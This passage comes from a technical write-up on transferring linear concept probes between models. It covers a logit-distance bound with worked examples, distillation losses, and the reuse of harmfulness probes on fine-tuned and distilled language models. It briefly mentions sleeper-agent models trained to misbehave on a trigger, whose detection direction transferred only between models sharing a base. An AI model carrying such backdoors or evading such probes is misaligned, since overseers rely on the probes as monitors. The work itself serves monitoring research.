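Nielsen and colleagues measure a concept by A instead of W partly because an invertible linear change of a model's coordinates leaves A the same but can change the length of W. A bound that used the length of W would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Nielsen and colleagues also say that concepts of interest generally align with the unembeddings. This is plausible for gender or language, which have word pairs, but less obvious for truthfulness.

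The factor ½ is larger than necessary. Step 1 uses the fact that the curvature of the logarithm of the softmax's denominator never exceeds 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that it never exceeds ½, and that no smaller limit would be correct. The limit of ½ follows from the curvature matrix, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, where pᵢ is the probability of output i. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ½, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest such sum. Nielsen and colleagues do not use this result, but using it in step 1 halves their bound to ¼‖A‖²d².

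### A new probe without labels

Step 2 does more than prove that a good probe exists. It gives a formula for one, and the formula contains no labelled examples. To carry a probe from the first model to the second:

1. Centre both sets of unembeddings and put the outputs in the same order in L and L′.
2. Subtract the average of the C weight vectors from each of them. The softmax ignores this change, but it can reduce ‖A‖. A logistic regression with weights w becomes the pair w/2 and −w/2, with the bias split in the same way.
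3. Compute A = L⁺W, where L⁺ = Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of L. The only matrix to invert is m × m.
4. Set W′ = L′A and keep the biases.

The second step is worth doing because writing the probe as w and 0, as many people would, doubles the bound without changing any probabilities.

Together, the last two steps multiply the old weights by L′L⁺, which is the least-squares linear map from the first model's unembeddings to the second's. Every token has an unembedding in both models, so the vocabulary supplies the matched pairs for the fit. If the models are linearly equivalent, the map is exactly Tᵀ, the conversion that the theorem about equal outputs required. Sadeghi and Becker also carry probes between models with a linear map, but they fit theirs to hidden states recorded on neutral text. The recipe here uses no text, although the tester will need some to measure d.

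Anyone who can run both models on unlabelled text can usually improve on L′A by recording the first probe's probabilities for each text and training a new probe on f′ to reproduce them. This directly minimises the left side of the theorem, so with enough text the guarantee covers the result too. With either method, the new probe reproduces the first one's mistakes, so if the first detects chemistry instead of harmfulness, the new one will too.

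### A worked example

We reuse the four-class image classifier from the last section, with r = 1, and a two-valued concept with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no biases. The probe's probability for the first value is 0.88 for cats, 0.12 for cars, and 0.5 for dogs and ships. Suppose a second classifier has the same unembeddings, but rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in length.

| Output | Unembedding, first model | Concept weights (row of A) | Unembedding, second model |
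|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | ½, −½ | (0, 2) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | (−2, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | −½, ½ | (0, −2) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | 0, 0 | (2, 0) |

Here LLᵀ is twice the identity matrix, so A is half of LᵀW. The matrix AᵀA has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so ‖A‖ is 1. The recipe gives the new weights ½·(0, 2) − ½·(0, −2) = (0, 2) for the first value and (0, −2) for the second.

If the second classifier gives photographs of cats the embedding (−0.05, 0.55), their logits are 1.1, 0.1, −1.1 and −0.1, compared with 1, 0, −1 and 0 in the first model. Each logit differs by 0.1, so the distance is √0.04 = 0.2. If the distance is 0.2 for every photograph, the theorem limits the average KL divergence to at most ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02 nats. For cats, the new probe's scores are 1.1 and −1.1, so it gives a probability of 0.900 where the old one gave 0.881. The actual divergence for cats is 0.002 nats,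 a tenth of the bound.

| Logit distance | Bound, ½‖A‖²d² | Bound with Nair's constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The baseline for these numbers is the error of the best constant answer, which is the lowest error a probe can reach while ignoring its input. It is never more than ln C. On a balanced yes-or-no concept with near-certain answers, always answering "one half" gives an error of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so a logit distance of 1 guarantees something only slightly better than guessing. Guessing has a lower error on a softer concept. On the concept in the example, its error is 0.33 nats for cats and cars and zero for dogs and ships, an average of 0.16, so a guarantee of 0.5 is uninformative there.

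We can check the theorem on the classifier from the last section, where a second model with shuffled classes lost the distinction between animals and vehicles even though its KL divergence from the first went to zero as r grew. Let the animal probe in the first model have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Then ‖A‖² is 2/r² and d² is 2r², so the bound is 2 nats for every r, and making the models more confident does not produce a false guarantee. The recipe returns weights of zero, which give a probe that always outputs one half. This is the best linear probe that the shuffled model allows, with an error of 0.33.

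### What makes the concept weights large

Sharp concepts have large concept weights, because A grows in proportion to the probe's weights. Fitting the probe with a stronger penalty gives a smaller ‖A‖ and a better guarantee, but the guarantee then applies to a softer concept.

The second cause is a probe that reads a direction in which the unembeddings barely vary. Suppose the unembeddings of "dog" and "ship" in the example were (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01), and a probe read the second axis with weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). Writing these weights in terms of the unembeddings would require huge coefficients, and ‖A‖ would be 100. No better theorem could avoid this, because a second model could lose the concept completely by setting the second entry of every embedding to zero, and its logit distance from the first would be only 0.01.

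The singular value decomposition of L splits the embedding space into m perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σᵢ. A step of length 1 along direction i moves the centred logits by a distance of σᵢ, while the pseudoinverse divides the probe's component along that direction by σᵢ. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses this decomposition to sort the directions of the final state in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models.

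Some of these values are very small in real models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix, which has 768 directions, drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. Centring the unembeddings can only make them smaller. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these last dozen or so directions, adding length to the hidden state without directly affecting the logits. A probe that read such a neuron's activity from the final embedding would have a very large ‖A‖, and a second model could lack this mechanism and still have similar logits. But if the smallest singular directions matter as much for prediction as the title of the 2026 paper reports, training may well preserve many of them for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

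There is also a connection to the inner product that Park and colleagues proposed. Since LLᵀ is k times the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, a two-valued probe with weights w/2 and −w/2 has

‖A‖² = wᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ w / (2k)

The numerator is the squared length of w under the causal inner product. Substituting this into the theorem gives a bound of ¼ · wᵀCov(g)⁻¹w · d²/k. The factor d²/k is the mean squared difference per token, so a large vocabulary does not by itself make the bound worse.

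### Choosing among the possible concept weights

A is not unique. There are more outputs than dimensions, so adding a nonzero vector n with Ln = 0 to any column of A leaves W = LA true. The pseudoinverse gives the A with the smallest operator norm, because any such n is orthogonal to the columns of that A. This choice therefore gives the smallest bound for a given d, but not necessarily the best probe on the second model. Adding n changes W′ whenever L′n is not zero, and only a test can show which W′ is better.

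This freedom in choosing A has a use that Nielsen and colleagues do not discuss. If the rows of A are zero for some outputs and its columns sum to zero, the proof uses only the logits of the remaining outputs, centred over those outputs alone. The proof still holds as long as the differences between the remaining outputs' unembeddings span the space. A tester could therefore leave out tokens that neither model would ever produce, whose logits may differ at random. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the logit distance counts such noise in full. The drawback of leaving out tokens is a larger ‖A‖, because the same probe must be built from fewer unembeddings.

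### From nats to changed predictions

Someone who runs a monitor wants to know how often the new probe will give a different result from the old one. The theorem does not give this frequency directly, but an answer can be derived from it.

Let ε be the bound on the average KL divergence, and let γ be the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the first probe's top two probabilities. Suppose the two probes prefer different values on some input. The first probe puts its own favourite ahead by at least γ, while the second puts another value level with it or ahead. The differences between their probabilities must then add up to at least γ. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence on that input is at least γ²/2. An average of ε leaves room for only so many inputs like this, so

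share of changed predictions ≤ 2ε/γ²

If ε is 0.02 and the first probe always assigns a probability of at least 0.88 to the value it predicts, then γ is 0.76 and at most 7% of the predictions change. If the minimum probability is 0.7 instead, γ is 0.4 and the limit is 25%. A real probe will give its top two values equal probability on some inputs, which makes γ zero and the formula useless. To handle this, one can choose a reasonable γ and add to the limit the share of inputs for which the top two probabilities differ by less than γ.

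A similar argument with scores in place of probabilities does better. Let z be the smallest gap between the first probe's top two scores. A prediction can change only if the squared distance between the two probes' scores is at least z²/2, and steps 2 and 3 of the proof limit the average of that squared distance to ‖A‖²d². Therefore

share of changed predictions ≤ 2‖A‖²d²/z²

In the example, cats and cars score 1 and −1, so z is 2. If we include the undecided dogs and ships in the count but not in z, the limit is 2 × 0.04/4 = 2% of all photographs, compared with 7% from the first formula. The second formula also solves the problem of sharp concepts, because multiplying the weights by ten multiplies both ‖A‖ and z by ten, and the limit stays the same.

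Either limit also bounds how much accuracy can drop. If the first probe is right on 75% of requests and at most 2% of its predictions change, the new probe is right on at least 73%.

### Which texts, outputs and layers the theorem covers

Like d, the guarantee is an average over the tester's texts, so errors on rare ones can still be large. If a new source contains some kinds of text up to ten times as often as the old one, the bound can grow tenfold. The guarantee doesn't cover text that the old source never contained.

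The two models also need the same outputs, because the recipe multiplies each row of A by the second model's unembedding for the same token. If two language models have different vocabularies, a tester can use the version with zero rows to restrict A to the tokens that both vocabularies contain, provided these still span the first model's embedding space, and measure the logit distance over those tokens only.

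The two models' embeddings don't need to have the same number of dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues list equal dimensions as an assumption behind most of their results, but this proof doesn't use it. If the second model has m′ dimensions, L′ is an m′ × k matrix and L′A is still defined. However, if m′ is much smaller than the first model's dimension, a small logit distance is hard to achieve, as the eigenvalues of the first model's logits show.

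The restriction to the last layer, which also applies to the theorem about equal outputs, is the most serious one in practice. It excludes, for example, the middle-layer probes of Marks and Tegmark and of Sakata and colleagues. A tester could refit such a probe on the final embedding and apply the theorem there, but some of the concept may no longer be linearly readable at that layer. Only empirical methods exist for middle layers. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), for instance, a probe trained on a small model and transferred to a larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

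Nielsen and colleagues expect a small logit distance to preserve other linear properties, such as parallel word pairs and linear relations, but they have not proved it.

### How tight the bound is in practice

The bound is often far too loose to be useful, even where the theorem applies. In one of the experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, on images of birds, the concept has 33 values, and a student model trained to match its teacher's logits ended up at a logit distance of 34. Guessing among 33 equally common values costs ln 33 = 3.5 nats. The bound is below that only if

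½ × ‖A‖² × 34² < 3.5

which requires ‖A‖ to be less than about 0.08. Nair's constant raises the threshold to 0.11. A concept can meet this condition only if the logits are long. For a probe with ‖A‖ = 0.08 and no biases to give one of the 33 values a probability of 0.9, with the rest shared equally, the vector of centred logits must have a length of at least 70 or so.

The theorem's bound looks worse for language models. Two models with vocabularies of 128,000 tokens whose centred logits typically differ by 0.1 have a logit distance of about 36. If the errors on different tokens are unrelated, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" typically differ by about 0.14. This difference amounts to at most 0.0025 nats, so for practical purposes both models encode the preference identically. But for a typical pair of tokens in a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the smallest possible ‖A‖² is about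 m/k, or 0.03, which makes the theorem's bound about 20 nats.

Nearly all of this slack comes from step 3. The operator norm allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between the two models' logits lies along the concept's direction. A tester with a particular probe can skip that step and compute the average of ‖Aᵀ(u(x) − u′(x))‖² directly. Half of this average is a valid bound and may be thousands of times smaller. Anyone with the full logits needed for d can also compute the concept's probabilities from both models, as the softmax of Aᵀu(x) + b and Aᵀu′(x) + b. Comparing these probabilities gives the error itself, again without labels.

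The theorem is therefore not the best tool for a single known concept. Its advantage is that one number, d, covers every concept with a given ‖A‖, including those that nobody has labelled or thought to look for. Someone training the second model can also use d as a quantity to minimise.

A large logit distance is not evidence that the second model has lost a concept. With r = 12, the shuffled classifier, which lost a concept, is at a distance of 17.0 from the original. A model that kept the original unembeddings but doubled every embedding would have doubled logits, and would also be at a distance of 17.0. It would still encode every concept of the original exactly, and a probe trained on the original could read them after its weights were halved.

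## How to train a student that keeps its teacher's concepts

A developer who distils a model chooses a loss, which measures the difference between student and teacher that training should reduce. That choice can determine whether a probe that works on the teacher has a counterpart in the student. The losses compared here need the teacher's probabilities or logits, so they don't apply to a model fine-tuned only on another model's texts.

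### Three losses

Let p and u be the teacher's probabilities and centred logits, and p′ and u′ the student's. Each loss is an average over the training inputs:

- **KL divergence:** Σ_y p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p′(y|x) )
- **Squared logit distance:** Σ_y ( u(x)_y − u′(x)_y )²
- **Absolute logit difference:** Σ_y | u(x)_y − u′(x)_y |

The slope of each loss shows how strongly it corrects an error. In the earlier example, the teacher gives three outputs the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001. If the student swaps the last two, the slope of KL divergence with respect to the student's logit for the second output is p′ − p, or −0.0008. The slope of squared logit distance is twice the gap between the student's and teacher's logits, or −4.4, and the slope of the absolute difference is −1. KL training will therefore barely correct the swap while larger errors remain elsewhere.

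Nielsen and colleagues include the absolute version because it makes training more stable. One badly wrong logit adds to the loss in proportion to its error instead of the error's square. They also prove that reducing this loss limits the logit distance d. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, then

d² ≤ 2|log τ| × (absolute logit difference)

This is because no centred logit can differ between the two models by more than 2|log τ|, so each squared difference is at most 2|log τ| times the absolute difference. With τ = 10⁻¹⁰, this factor is 46, compared with about 2 × 10¹³ for KL divergence.

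Ba and Caruana trained students to match their teachers' logits in 2014, a year before Hinton and colleagues published their method based on KL divergence. Hinton's method divides all logits by a temperature T before the softmax. As T grows, the probabilities become nearly uniform and T² times the KL divergence approaches ‖u − u′‖²/(2k), so squared logit distance is a limiting case of Hinton's loss. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a high temperature makes KL training match logits and a temperature near zero makes it match labels. In the paper's experiments, squared error on the logits beat KL divergence, which the paper explained by differences in the layer before the output. KL divergence at a low temperature, however, reduced the harm from wrong labels.

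Developers rarely distill language models at high temperatures. Most methods leave the temperature at 1, according to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). The term "logits distillation" can be misleading because it often means KL divergence computed from the logits, as in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026).

### Spirals, photographs and birds

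Nielsen and colleagues compared the three losses on three datasets. For each dataset, they trained five teachers on labelled data, then five students of each kind per teacher.

The first dataset contains points in a plane, in seven classes along spiral arms. Teachers and students were networks with two hidden layers of 512 units and two-dimensional embeddings. The second dataset is CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The teachers for CIFAR-100 were ResNet-50 networks and the students were smaller ResNet-18 networks, all with 50-dimensional embeddings.

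The third dataset, SUB, is the only one with concepts to probe. It contains generated pictures of birds from 33 species, each altered to show one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turned each picture into 768 numbers, which a shallow network reduced to a ten-dimensional embedding. The teachers learned both species and attributes. The students had the same architecture and learned only from their teachers' outputs for the 33 species.

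| Dataset | Loss | Label accuracy | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 | – |
| | Absolute | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | – |
| | Squared | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 | – |
| | Absolute | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 | – |
| | Squared | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 | – |
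| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| | Absolute | 0.92 | 0.15 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| | Squared | 0.92 | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The SUB teachers scored 0.92 on both species and attributes, while random guessing would score 0.03 on attributes. Someone who checked only species would slightly prefer the KL students, even though linear classifiers could recover almost no information about attributes from those students' embeddings.

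On SUB, the KL students were further from their teachers than the other students were, even in KL divergence, which they had been trained to minimise (0.65 against 0.15 and 0.17). These figures are for test images, and the KL students may have fitted the training images well and generalised badly. On the spirals, too, the KL students were further from their teachers in KL divergence. So neither experiment gives an example of two models that agree closely in KL divergence but not in their concepts. Both are good evidence that KL divergence was the worse training loss, but we can't tell from them whether a student with a really small KL divergence would have kept the attributes.

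CIFAR-100 separates the two measures better, although it has no concept to probe. The KL students were slightly closer to their teachers in KL divergence than the other students were, but their embeddings were much less similar to their teachers', with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.77. The small lead in KL divergence may not be real, because the published error margins pool the five teachers with a formula that ignores differences between them. Even if the KL divergences were equal, they would not explain the gap in correlation, but the difference in logit distance could, since it was 23.5 for the KL students and 17 for the others.

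Nielsen and colleagues' two tables give conflicting results for the linear identifiability dissimilarity, d_rep, on the spirals, so the correlations are safer evidence. A plot of the embeddings also supports the correlations. Class 1 lies next to classes 2 and 6 in the teacher and in the student trained on absolute differences, but not in the KL student.

In the SUB results, the logit students had a correlation of 0.99 with their teachers but still lost 17 to 20 points of concept accuracy, so a probe needs testing even when the correlation is nearly perfect. The KL students received the same 768 numbers from which their teachers had learned the attributes, so they must have discarded the attribute information before the embedding. A probe on an earlier layer might have worked.

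Training the teachers on the attributes also favoured logit matching in this experiment. A concept that a teacher learns without being trained on it may affect the teacher's logits much less, so a student could fail to learn it with little increase in any of the three losses.

### How many dimensions the student needs

A student's embeddings usually have fewer dimensions than its teacher's. If the teacher has m dimensions and the student has m′, the squared distance between their logits is at least the sum of the m − m′ smallest eigenvalues of the teacher's logits, whichever loss the student trains on. In the earlier example, the teacher had 100 dimensions, with ninety eigenvalues of 10 and ten of 0.01. A student with 90 dimensions could reach a squared distance of 0.1, but one with 80 could not get below 100.1.

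A developer can compute this limit before training anything. The eigenvalues are those of the k × k matrix average( u(x)u(x)ᵀ ). The m × m matrix LLᵀ · average( f(x)f(x)ᵀ ) has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the developer can use it instead.

Anyone with the teacher's logits u(x) can also predict what will happen to a particular concept before training the student. A student that reaches the limit has logits Pu(x), where P projects the teacher's logits onto the m′ directions in which they vary most. On this ideal student, a probe with concept weights A would give the scores AᵀPu(x) + b, which can be compared with the original scores. This check is useful because the directions are ranked only by how much the logits vary, so a concept that matters a great deal to an auditor but rarely affects the output may be among the first lost.

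Nielsen and colleagues varied the student's size on SUB from two to ten dimensions, with one teacher and five students of each kind at each size. The KL students needed three dimensions to match the teacher's accuracy on species. The logit students needed six, presumably because they used some of their dimensions on the rest of the teacher's logits. But the logit students' concept accuracy rose with size, while the KL students' stayed close to chance at every size. A developer with a very small student may therefore have to choose between matching the teacher's accuracy on the task and keeping its concepts.

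In language models, KL students have kept concepts much better. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used KL divergence at temperature 2 to distill Pythia-410M, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers, into students of the same depth whose hidden states have 128 to 1,024 numbers. They then fitted new probes to layer 12 of the teacher and of three students. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for the teacher and two of those students.

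| Concept | Teacher | Student, 1,024 | Student, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Is French | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Contains code | 84.0 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Is about sports | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Is a legal text | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Is a medical text | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.1 |

With 800 test texts per concept, most of these differences are within the noise. The students did not match the teacher's outputs closely, with a KL divergence of 1.32 nats per token for the narrowest student and 0.59 for the one as wide as the teacher.

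The contrast with SUB is most likely due to the kind of concept tested. French text makes French words likely, so a student that fails to represent the language will have a higher KL divergence from its teacher on nearly every token. A bird's crest colour only shifts the probabilities of species that the teacher already rates as very unlikely. It may also matter that Sarkar and Deka probed the middle of the network and averaged the hidden states over each text. A classifier that saw only the words could probably also recognise French or legal language, so the probes' results may have little to do with the distillation. Repeating the test with a concept such as truthfulness would be more informative, using statements whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are true.

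### The cost of matching unlikely tokens

Squared logit distance gives unlikely outputs the same weight as likely ones, so the student also copies any noise in the teacher's logits. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but ran no experiments on language models, where it should be most severe.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, measured how lopsided the probabilities are. In a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, only 0.0023% of the token probabilities exceeded 0.01, which is about one token per position in a vocabulary of 50,000. They distilled this model into one with 0.1 billion parameters, using a family of losses that compare log-odds for all pairs of tokens y and z:

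½ Σ_y Σ_z w₁(y) w₂(z) [ (u_y − u_z) − (u′_y − u′_z) ]²

The weights w₁ and w₂ each sum to one. If both are uniform, the loss equals the squared logit distance divided by k. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much the student's answers overlap with reference answers, averaged over five sets of instructions. The teacher scored 23.0. The last column follows from algebra, not from the paper's experiments.

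| Loss | Score | Does a small loss ensure a small logit distance? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 16.7 | No |
| Squared difference of uncentred logits | 8.6 | Yes |
| Squared logit distance / k | 13.4 | Yes |
| Both weights equal to the student's probabilities | 20.7 | No |
| One weight uniform, the other the student's probabilities | 19.9 | Yes, d² ≤ 2k × loss |

Plain logit matching did worse than KL divergence. Centring the logits helped a lot, because otherwise the student must also reproduce a constant offset that doesn't affect the probabilities.

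Weighting by the student's own probabilities gave the best score, but it removes what makes logit distance useful for concepts. The loss becomes the variance of the logit differences under those probabilities. For two similar models, this is about twice their KL divergence, and it neglects unlikely tokens just as KL divergence does. The mixed version in the last row keeps a guarantee and scores less than a point lower. It looks like the best starting point of the five for a developer who wants good answers and readable concepts, although Kim, Shin and colleagues scored answers and did not probe for concepts.

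The ranking also changes with the task. When Kim, Shin and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 2-billion one with only 1,000 examples, the student trained with the student-weighted loss, which had performed best on GPT-2, solved none of the arithmetic problems. The student trained with KL divergence solved 24%, and the one trained with a version that combined the teacher's and the student's probabilities solved 26%.

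### Training from the top probabilities alone

Storing 128,000 or more logits for every token of training text takes a lot of space, so many developers keep only the teacher's k′ most likely tokens. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports published values of k′ from 10 to 128. Developers usually then rescale the teacher's and student's probabilities for the kept tokens so that each set sums to one, and minimise the KL divergence between the two sets.

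With rescaling, the student can put any amount of probability on the other tokens without changing the loss. In an example from Khanbayov and Kurban, the developer keeps four of twelve tokens. If the student lowers its logits for all four by the same amount, the total probability of the other eight can rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The loss stays at zero, while the full KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.335 nats.

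In practice the effect is smaller but measurable. When Llama 3.1 8B was distilled into Llama 3.2 1B with the top 256 tokens and no other loss, the student gave the remaining tokens a total probability of 0.078, compared with 0.022 for the teacher and 0.047 for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding the ordinary loss on real text reduced the gap between the two students to about a quarter of its size. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) describes a related effect in models of children's stories. The share of tokens predicted extremely badly, with a loss above 10 nats, was 0.6% after training on the full distribution, 1.6% with the top 15 tokens and 2.9% with the top 5.

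One repair is to add a "tail bucket", an extra category that holds all the probability outside the top tokens. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) presents this as one of two options, and Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found that the bucket stopped the student's tail probability from growing when the student trained on its own texts. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly separates the total probability of the top tokens from its division among them, and applies the temperature only to the division. Applying a high temperature to everything is unstable because the teacher then spreads its probability over k′ tokens while the student spreads its own over the whole vocabulary, and training cannot make the two agree.

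The bucket fixes the total probability of the unlikely tokens but not their relative probabilities, which probably held the information about attributes on SUB. In the proof for models with equal outputs, recovering an embedding of m numbers from log-odds takes m equations, and therefore m + 1 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed on seven teachers that m + 1 tokens are enough, which for Qwen3-8B means 4,097. The published values of k′ are 14 to 500 times too small for this. But a student sees different top tokens after different texts, so it may still learn more about the teacher than any single list contains.

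A developer who has the teacher's weights can store the embedding f(x) instead and multiply it by the unembeddings during training to recover every logit, so any of the losses above can use the full vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B, the embedding takes 8,192 bytes per token of text, compared with 1,536 for the top 256 probabilities and 303,872 for all the logits. With KL divergence, students trained from stored embeddings predicted text better than students trained on the top 1,024 tokens for three of five teachers, but worse for both Qwen3 teachers.

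Storing a random sample of tokens also saves space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that storing only the top tokens gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and that a suitably reweighted random sample removes the bias. The method is designed for KL divergence. For logit distance, one could draw tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, compute the sample variance of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities, and multiply it by the vocabulary size k. This gives an unbiased estimate of ‖u − u′‖². The estimate would be noisy with few tokens, and it is not yet known how well a student would train on it.

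### Judging a finished student

Someone who receives a distilled model and wants to rely on the teacher's concepts can work through these checks:

1. **Ask for the exact loss.** The name "logit distillation" is not enough. The answer should include the weights on the tokens, the temperature, the number of stored tokens and what happened to the remaining probability.
2. **Measure KL divergence and logit distance on new inputs.** The SUB students show that training on a quantity doesn't guarantee a low value of it on test data.
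3. **Compare the logit distance with the limit set by the student's dimensions.** If the two are close, more training won't help, and only a wider student could come closer.
4. **Fit a new probe to the student and run the teacher's converted probe as well.** If only the new one works, the student has kept the concept but the conversion has failed.
5. **Include a concept that hardly affects the likely outputs.** Language and topic are easy cases, and a student that keeps them may still have lost others.
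6. **Probe an earlier layer if the final embedding fails.** The student may have dropped the concept only at the end.
7. **Test the student's ordinary abilities at the same time.** In the GPT-2 experiment, the loss with the most direct guarantee for concepts gave worse answers than KL divergence.
8. **Repeat the comparison with several students.** Training runs differ, and a result from one student may not hold for the next one trained the same way.

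## How to carry a probe from one language model to another

The guarantee based on logit distance does not cover middle layers, where most testers probe, or tokens that only one model has, so testers usually have to try the probe on the second model and measure how well it works. A base model's probe often works unchanged on a fine-tuned version of that model, but moving a probe between unrelated models requires a map between their hidden states.

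### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to that model's two successors, a distilled reasoning model and the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both groups contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's hidden states, averaged over the last eight tokens. Each test used types of prompt absent from training.

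The table gives the AUROC of the old probe, the AUROC of a new probe trained on the successor, and the angle between the difference-of-means vectors of the base model and the successor.

| Base model | Base AUROC | Distilled: old probe | New probe | Angle | Chat: old probe | New probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
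| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

The old probe scored about as well on the successors as on the base model, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027. The new probe is a better baseline, because the successors were slightly easier to probe. The old probe scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than the new one, and 450 prompts are too few to rule out somewhat larger losses.

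An angle of 35° sounds large, but a probe can tolerate it. Suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and measure the gap between their average scores in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that points at an angle θ to the difference of means keeps a share cos θ of this gap. For 35° that is 82%, which would lower the AUROC for the distilled Llama model from 0.930 to 0.886. The quarter turn of the toy model's twin, by contrast, would leave nothing, since cos 90° is zero.

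The old probe scored 0.897 on the distilled Llama model, slightly above this prediction. Across the four distilled models it kept 88 to 98% of the gap, where the angles predict 82 to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the probe's scores. In the toy model, for example, the difference of means is (2, 0.5). If a successor's were (2.6, −0.7), it would have turned by 29°, but the probe with weights (2, 1) would still score true statements 4.5 points higher than false ones on average. The pattern did not hold for the chat models, two of which kept slightly less of the gap than the angle predicts.

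Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by a similar amount to the harmfulness direction. The size of the angle did not predict how well the probe worked, so an auditor should measure the probe's accuracy on the successor directly.

On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts from other sources, the old probe's AUROC again changed little, by −0.015 to +0.053. But the probes were much weaker on these prompts, scoring 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe scored 0.755 and a newly trained one scored 0.815.

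AUROC can also stay stable when scores shift relative to the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench requests on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models. Anyone who reuses a probe should at least recalibrate its threshold on the new model.

The models' shared history plausibly explains these results. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in which two copies of an image network continued training from a common checkpoint, with the data in different orders. If the checkpoint was late enough, every network on the straight line between their final weights had low error. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 3% of the way through training was late enough, and for ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet dataset, 20%. A fine-tuned language model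 branches off after all of its base model's pretraining, but the comparison is loose because fine-tuning also changes the data.

There is little reason to expect a probe trained on one model to work unchanged on another with a different base model. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger carried over between these models only when they had the same base model.

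### The rule for carrying a probe through a map

Let A be the model with the probe and B the new model, with hidden states h_A and h_B. These may have different lengths. The tester runs both models on the same unlabelled texts and fits two affine maps, which are linear maps with a constant added:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c and h_A ≈ N h_B + e

Each map comes from its own regression. N is not the inverse of M, which doesn't exist when the lengths differ.

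The old probe needs a hidden state from A. Substituting the approximation from B gives

w·h_A + b ≈ w·(N h_B + e) + b = (Nᵀw)·h_B + (w·e + b)

The new weights are therefore Nᵀw, the old weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map's matrix, and the new bias is b + w·e. In the equal-outputs case, the matrix T took the place of N.

For a steering vector v, the tester uses the forward map instead, which gives Mv.

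Using the steering rule on a probe can ruin it. Suppose B's hidden states are the toy model's embeddings with the second entry multiplied by 100. The probe (2, 1) should become (2, 0.01), which keeps all the scores the same. The steering rule would turn it into (2, 100). With no bias, the false sentence "Paris is in Peru" would then score 9,998 and the true sentence "Rome is in Italy" would score 4.

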